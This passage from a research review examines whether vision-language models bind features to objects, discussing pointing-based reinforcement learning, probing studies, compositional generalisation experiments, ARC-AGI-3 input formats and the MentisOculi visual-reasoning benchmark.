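| Points, reward for location | 39.3% | 11.7% | 64.7% | 60.9% |

Points were slightly better than boxes for counting, where a model has to find each object but doesn't need its outline. The two were about equal on spatial questions. Rewarding the location raised the box version's scores by 0.5 to 2.8 points on all six benchmarks, but made no consistent difference for the point version. The researchers suggest that the point reward is too coarse to learn from, because it is the same wherever the point falls inside the object.

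The version that reasoned without locations is a poor baseline. Its answers became steadily shorter during reinforcement learning, and it ended up worse than the starting model. Its 40-point gap with the best pointing version on EmbSpatial therefore mostly reflects a training run that went wrong. The 12-point gain over the starting model is more informative, but it can't separate the effect of locations from that of the other training.

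### Does the skill carry over to new tasks?

A model that learned a general habit of examining objects one at a time should also improve on unfamiliar tasks. The table lists gains over the untrained model, in percentage points, on tests from the same sources as the training questions and on tests from other sources.

| Method | Same source as training | Other sources |
|---|---|---|
| ViGoRL, 3B | SAT-2 +16.8 | RoboSpatial +12.7, BLINK +4.1 |
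| GRIT, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | VSR +23.4, TallyQA +7.0 | GQA +7.4, MathVista +1.3, MME +0.4 |
| Ground-R1, 7B | Average of VisCoT +9.2 | MME-RealWorld +12.4, POPE +5.9, MM-Vet +2.7, SEED +0.2, RealWorldQA +0.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B with points and a reward for location | MultihopSpatial +14.3, SpatialMQA +13.7, VSR +8.0 | EmbSpatial +11.8, TallyBench +6.0, CountQA +1.8 |

Models improved on other tests, but usually by less, and some gains were close to zero. Part of the transfer is also unrelated to pointing, since ordinary GRPO gained more than ViGoRL on RoboSpatial. Ordinary fine-tuning on GRIT's 20 training examples scored higher on GQA than GRIT did (64.6% against 62.8%). The results are a little better for InternVL3-2B, which gained 34 points on GQA with GRIT but started from 29%.

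When Fan and colleagues increased the number of training questions from 20 to 7,000, accuracy grew more slowly on the unfamiliar tests than on the familiar ones. They conclude that the variety of training questions matters more than the number. V\*Bench is only a weak test of transfer, because ViGoRL's training questions for visual search used photographs from the same collection and also asked about small objects.

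These benchmarks mostly test counting, spatial relations and reading fine detail. Sarch and colleagues suggest that pointing helps a model bind features, but none of their experiments measures how often a model gives an object its neighbour's colour. The search experiment with 2,000 synthetic images comes closer to measuring this, although it relied on supervised traces.

### What reinforcement learning changes inside a model

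Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, looked for the source of such gains in a setting without pointing. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO to play four simple games, like crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole. Between training steps, they asked it questions about still images from the games, such as how many holes there were. Its answers improved by up to 11 points, while a version trained to imitate expert play didn't improve on these questions.

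They then trained probes to answer the same questions from the vision encoder's output and from two layers of the language model. In the frozen lake game, the encoder probe stayed between 66% and 69% throughout training, while a probe on layer 17 of the language model rose from 81% to 92%. The pattern was the same in two other games, and in the remaining one the encoder probe was almost perfect from the start. Reinforcement learning apparently changed how the language model used the image, but had little effect on what the encoder extracted from it. This fits the view that the information is present but poorly read out.

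The change in attention was small. The average image token received 0.34 times as much attention as the average token before training and 0.36 times as much afterwards, while text tokens received about 2.7 times as much in both cases. To test whether this shift matters, the researchers took the untrained model and added a constant to the attention scores of all image tokens in the later layers. This produced part of the improvement that training had. They chose the constants by trying many values, so the effect may be overstated. Adding a constant also raises attention to every object equally, so it can't direct a model to one object at a time.

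## Whether larger and newer models outgrow the failures

Most of the evidence on binding comes from the leading models of 2024 and 2025 or from open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Newer models score higher on many vision tests. They may bind better, but they may also have learned the combinations that a test uses, or they may have received the picture as text, which removes the need to bind anything from pixels.

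### Old tests and newer models

Researchers rarely give the same test to several generations of models, so most comparisons rely on similar tests with different pictures. One exception is Skalski (2026), *GPT 5.6 Sol is the best "vision" model OpenAI ever released*, which compared two generations of OpenAI models on a benchmark from Roboflow, a company that sells computer vision tools. GPT-5.5 scored 64.9% on counting, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.0%. On drawing a box around each object, the score rose from 13.8 to 46.2 out of 100. That gain matters for pointing, because a model needs accurate coordinates to use them to go through objects one by one. GPT-5.6 Sol still sometimes drew neat rows of boxes that matched nothing in the image.

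Sina's *AI数不清楚自己画过的三角形* (2026) describes another recent test, ReGap-Bench, from researchers at Nanyang Technological University and Alibaba's DAMO Academy. In a preliminary experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 counted all the shapes in a picture correctly 96.5% of the time. The table lists these scores beside earlier ones.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for a target that resembles the distractors | 2024: about 90% with 5 objects, much lower with more (four commercial models) | 2026: no mistakes with up to 32 letters (Claude Opus 4.8) |
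| Counting separate shapes | 2024: very accurate up to 5, much worse from 6 (the same four models) | 2026: 96.5% (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| Counting overlapping shapes | 2024: 66% on circles (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 2025: 9% on eight shapes of one colour, 29% with different colours (average of three reasoning models) |
| Counting on Roboflow's benchmark | GPT-5.5: 64.9% | July 2026: 73.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

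Only the last row compares two models on the same test. In the search row, the 2024 models did a conjunction search, while Claude Opus 4.8 looked for a T among Ls of the same colour, which doesn't require pairing a colour with a shape. Claude's improvement is also uneven, since it did badly at Wick's search for a tilted bar, which people find easy.

The later pictures of overlapping shapes were much harder than the earlier ones, so the apparent decline in scores may not mean that models got worse. In the BlindTest benchmark, Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues drew five to nine circles in two rows, like the Olympic rings, so a random guess at the number is right 20% of the time. In 2025, Budny and colleagues used sets of eight irregular, heavily overlapping shapes. BlindTest's first scores come from 2024 models and are no guide to current ones. Researchers still use the benchmark to measure basic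 geometric perception, for instance in *Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration* (2026).

Counting has clearly improved, but ReGap-Bench found that Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 72.0% when it was asked how many shapes of one kind, such as parallelograms, a picture contained. Yet the model could tell whether a single cropped shape was a parallelogram 95.9% of the time. ReGap-Bench concludes that the model sees the shapes well enough but can't keep track of which ones it has already checked.

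Compounding could explain the same drop. If a model classifies each shape correctly 95.9% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets all of eight shapes right in 0.959⁸, or 72%, of pictures. With twelve shapes the figure is 61%, and at least one of the benchmark's pictures seems to have that many. (Some mistakes would cancel out in a count, so the real figures would be a little higher.)

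Their next experiment is better evidence that keeping track matters. They printed a number beside each shape, which doesn't make the shape any clearer, and counting accuracy rose by 6 to 17.5 points depending on the model. GPT and Qwen3-VL gained the most. Gemini gained only about 6 points, but it had already numbered the shapes itself in 52% of its answers to the unnumbered pictures, whereas GPT referred to the shapes systematically in only 15.5%. So some newer models now often go through objects one by one in words.

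### More data or more varied data

Training on more data could help in two ways. A model could learn a conjunctive code, which would work on familiar combinations of features but fail on new ones. Or, with enough combinations in its training data, it might learn a general way of combining features that also works for objects absent from that data. Both models would score the same on familiar combinations, so distinguishing them requires testing on combinations held out of training.

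In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) tested image classifiers on combinations of features that were absent from training. Each image showed one object with two labelled features, such as colour and shape, and each feature had n possible values. In training, each value appeared in only k combinations, which left n(n − k) combinations for the test. With n = 3 and k = 2, the networks saw six of the nine combinations and classified them almost perfectly. On the other three, their accuracy at recognising handwritten digits fell by about 78%, although in every data set accuracy on at least one feature fell much less.

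The researchers then increased the number of training images from 7,500 to 30,000 without adding combinations. Accuracy on new combinations still dropped by 60% to 80%.

That experiment used k = 1, the most extreme case. If every red object is a square and every square is red, a model can't tell from the images whether "red" refers to the colour or the shape, however many such images it sees. The result shows that repeating the same combinations doesn't help, but scale may still be useful because a larger collection of internet images normally contains more combinations as well as more copies.

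Variety had a large effect. Networks that saw fewer than 10% of the combinations did no better than chance on the rest. Those that saw 25% to 75% reached 60% to 80% accuracy, and those that saw more than 75% passed 90% on most of the data sets. These scores are optimistic because Uselis and colleagues used results on the test images to pick the best version of each network.

As variety increased, the networks' internal vectors also changed. The vector for an object came closer to a simple sum of a colour vector and a shape vector. In a network where this holds exactly, one can work out the vector for an object it has never seen:

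blue circle = blue square + red circle − red square

Uselis and colleagues prove that, with such an additive code, two combinations per value are enough for perfect generalisation. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, that is 200 combinations out of 10,000. But in their experiments, a strongly additive code appeared only after the network had seen more than 75% of the combinations, which here would be more than 7,500. The code therefore seems to need far more than 200 combinations to develop.

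Internet data covers far fewer combinations. In LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images, most adjective-noun pairs never occur, and plausible ones such as "melted apple" are rare or missing. CLIP and DINOv2, which were trained on large collections, had a partly additive code. The researchers' method for reading this code identified some features of new combinations more than 90% of the time in at least one of the two models. CLIP was better with colours and DINOv2 with shapes, and neither was reliable on everything.

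All of these images contained one object, so none of the experiments tested binding. An additive code is compositional, so it loses track of which features belong to which object once a network sums several objects into one vector. Training on more varied data could therefore make a model better at handling new objects but no less likely to mix up two objects in one scene, unless the model keeps their tokens separate. The small transformers that Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh trained later did learn to bind new objects, but their training was designed to teach binding.

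Nobody outside the companies knows which combinations the leading models have seen, and for some tests the models may have seen the test format itself. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gives an example from the foundation's older ARC puzzles, in which the solver sees pairs of coloured grids and must find the rule that turns one into the other. The foundation gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think the grids as numbers, without naming the benchmark or saying which number stood for which colour, but the model's reasoning still used the correct colours. The foundation infers that ARC data is well represented in the model's training, and adds that a company can generate millions of similar puzzles to train on. Search displays and overlapping circles are at least as easy to generate. This doesn't mean any company has trained on them, but it makes rising scores on such tests harder to interpret.

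### ARC-AGI-3 and the difference between a picture and a grid of numbers

ARC-AGI-3 looks like the clearest case of models overcoming a visual weakness. It is a set of turn-based puzzle games on a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours. Players get no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored below 1%. By November, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 100%.

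Those scores are weak evidence about vision if the models received no images of the games. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explain that each action returns only the current level and a text version of the frame. Their tokenizer turns each cell into one token, so a frame is a list of about 4,096 numbers.

Bigio and Sanders were writing in July about GPT-5.6 Sol, and ARC Prize's published account of the later GPT-6 Astra doesn't state the input format. However, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% only with a "provider adapter". According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the adapter keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. Bigio and Sanders had switched on the same two settings, and neither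 adds an image, so the 100% run very probably used text.

The adapter raised GPT-6 Astra's best score from 62.7% to 99.9%. The two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Since these settings affect only what a model remembers, a large part of the earlier failure was not caused by vision.

A model can also master the games without seeing any screenshots. The developers of Strands Agents, a software kit for building AI agents, stored each board as a text file and gave Claude Opus 5 basic tools for searching files and running commands, and it scored 99.95%.

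A text grid does part of the binding for the model, because each number gives the colour of one cell and its place in the list gives the position. The model can't attach a colour to the wrong place unless it misreads the list. The model still has to group cells into objects, which is awkward because a cell and the one below it are about 64 tokens apart. But a short program can do the grouping exactly by joining neighbouring cells of the same colour. GPT-6 Astra built its own board parsers when ARC Prize let it write code.

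Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, compared the two formats directly, using Gemini 3.1 Pro on the opening level of one game. The benchmark gives credit for a level according to

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

where h is the number of actions a typical person needs and a the number the model used. A model that takes twice as many actions as a person gets a quarter of the credit. People needed about 10 actions on this level, which gives the credit in the last column.

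| Input | Actions | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Grid as numbers | 200 to 300, without reaching the goal | 0% |
| Picture | 12 to 24 | 69% to 17% |
| Picture and a description of the layout | 12 | 69% |
| The same, and the ability to run code | 6 | 115% (the maximum) |

Banwait concludes that perception, not planning, limits models on this benchmark. The evidence is thin because it comes from one trial on one level, and the ranges in the first two rows are odd for a single trial. In a second comparison, the model failed a harder level from screenshots alone and solved it in 6 actions with a briefing. But the briefing explained what each object did, which players are meant to discover by acting. A model can see a switch perfectly and still not know that it opens a door. The foundation says it designed the games to test reasoning rather than perception.

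Images don't always help, either. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) reports that replacing the text grids with images lowered the scores of OpenAI's o4-mini on the older ARC puzzles. The images conveyed the overall layout but made the model less precise about individual cells. That could explain the difference from mazes, since an ARC answer has to be right in every cell, while a player in a maze mostly needs to see where the walls are. According to ARC Prize, one prize-winning system for ARC-AGI-3 receives both a rendered image and the text grid and relies on whichever is more useful at the time.

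The ARC-AGI-3 scores are better evidence about combining facts. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. To do that, a model must infer rules from many frames and plan with them. The mid-sized models that Dai and colleagues tested often chose the wrong cards even when they had every fact as text, but the strongest models of late 2026 can combine facts in text over long sequences, at least if they keep their notes and have time to reason.

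### Whether drawing the intermediate steps helps

Models can easily avoid visual reasoning in any grid puzzle by turning the grid into text. In *MentisOculi*, Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026) made puzzles that are hard to put into words, with irregular pieces and cars parked at odd angles. They tested whether models reason better when they can draw the intermediate steps, as people picture a move before making it.

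The benchmark has five tasks. A model has to fill an outline with pieces, fold a hinged chain into a given shape, predict where the holes in a folded sheet of paper will be once it is unfolded, get a red car out of a crowded car park, or restore a picture by sliding its tiles. Each task has five levels, which require one to five steps, with 30 puzzles per level.

When reasoning only in text, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-VL got worse with every added step, and no model beat guessing at level 5. Apart from Gemini 3, the models didn't reliably beat guessing even at level 1, except when filling outlines. If a model fails at a single step, errors that build up over a long sequence can't be the main cause of its failures.

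Zeller and colleagues compared several kinds of visual aid on the car park task. Versions of Gemini that draw pictures as they reason generally did worse than versions that only write. Two video models, which had to show the solution as a video, never did better than chance. They also trained an open model to produce internal image-like tokens between its words. This model did better than the text models at levels 2 and 3 but fell close to chance at level 5. Training the same model on text alone worked nearly as well. With 30 puzzles per level, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 18 points, so the test could have missed a modest gain.

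Two further experiments looked for the cause. In one, the researchers described the car park in text, giving each car's centre, size, angle and direction of movement. Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 then did as well as people, although the text version requires calculating possible collisions. They could plan the moves, so the failure must lie in reading the picture or in updating that information as the cars move. Binding may play a part, because the text lists every object with its properties already attached, but the experiment can't distinguish a binding failure from imprecise reading of positions.

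In the other experiment, the researchers replaced the models' own drawings with correct ones. This helped a lot with filling outlines, where the Gemini versions that draw overtook those that only write. With hinges and folded paper, the versions that draw only caught up, and on the remaining tasks the models didn't reliably beat guessing even with correct drawings. So the models drew badly and also made poor use of correct drawings.

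GPT-5.1 wrote on average 13 times as many tokens at its highest reasoning setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy barely changed. Tools for cropping and resizing made no real difference either. People spent longer on harder puzzles, whereas Gemini 3 wrote no more at level 5 than at level 3. Its accuracy on the car park task matched that of people who had 5 to 10 seconds. The five people in the comparison were doctoral students, two of whom had helped to create the benchmark, so their results show roughly how well people can do rather than how well most would.

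These models date from late 2025, and stronger ones have followed. Zeller and colleagues did test two generations of Gemini on the car park task. The drawing version of Gemini 3 solved nearly twice as many puzzles in text as the drawing version of Gemini 2.5, but a larger share of the puzzles it solved were solved only in text or only in drawings. That share has to grow when text improves a lot and drawing improves little, so the increase mainly shows that the model's drawing hadn't kept up with its text.
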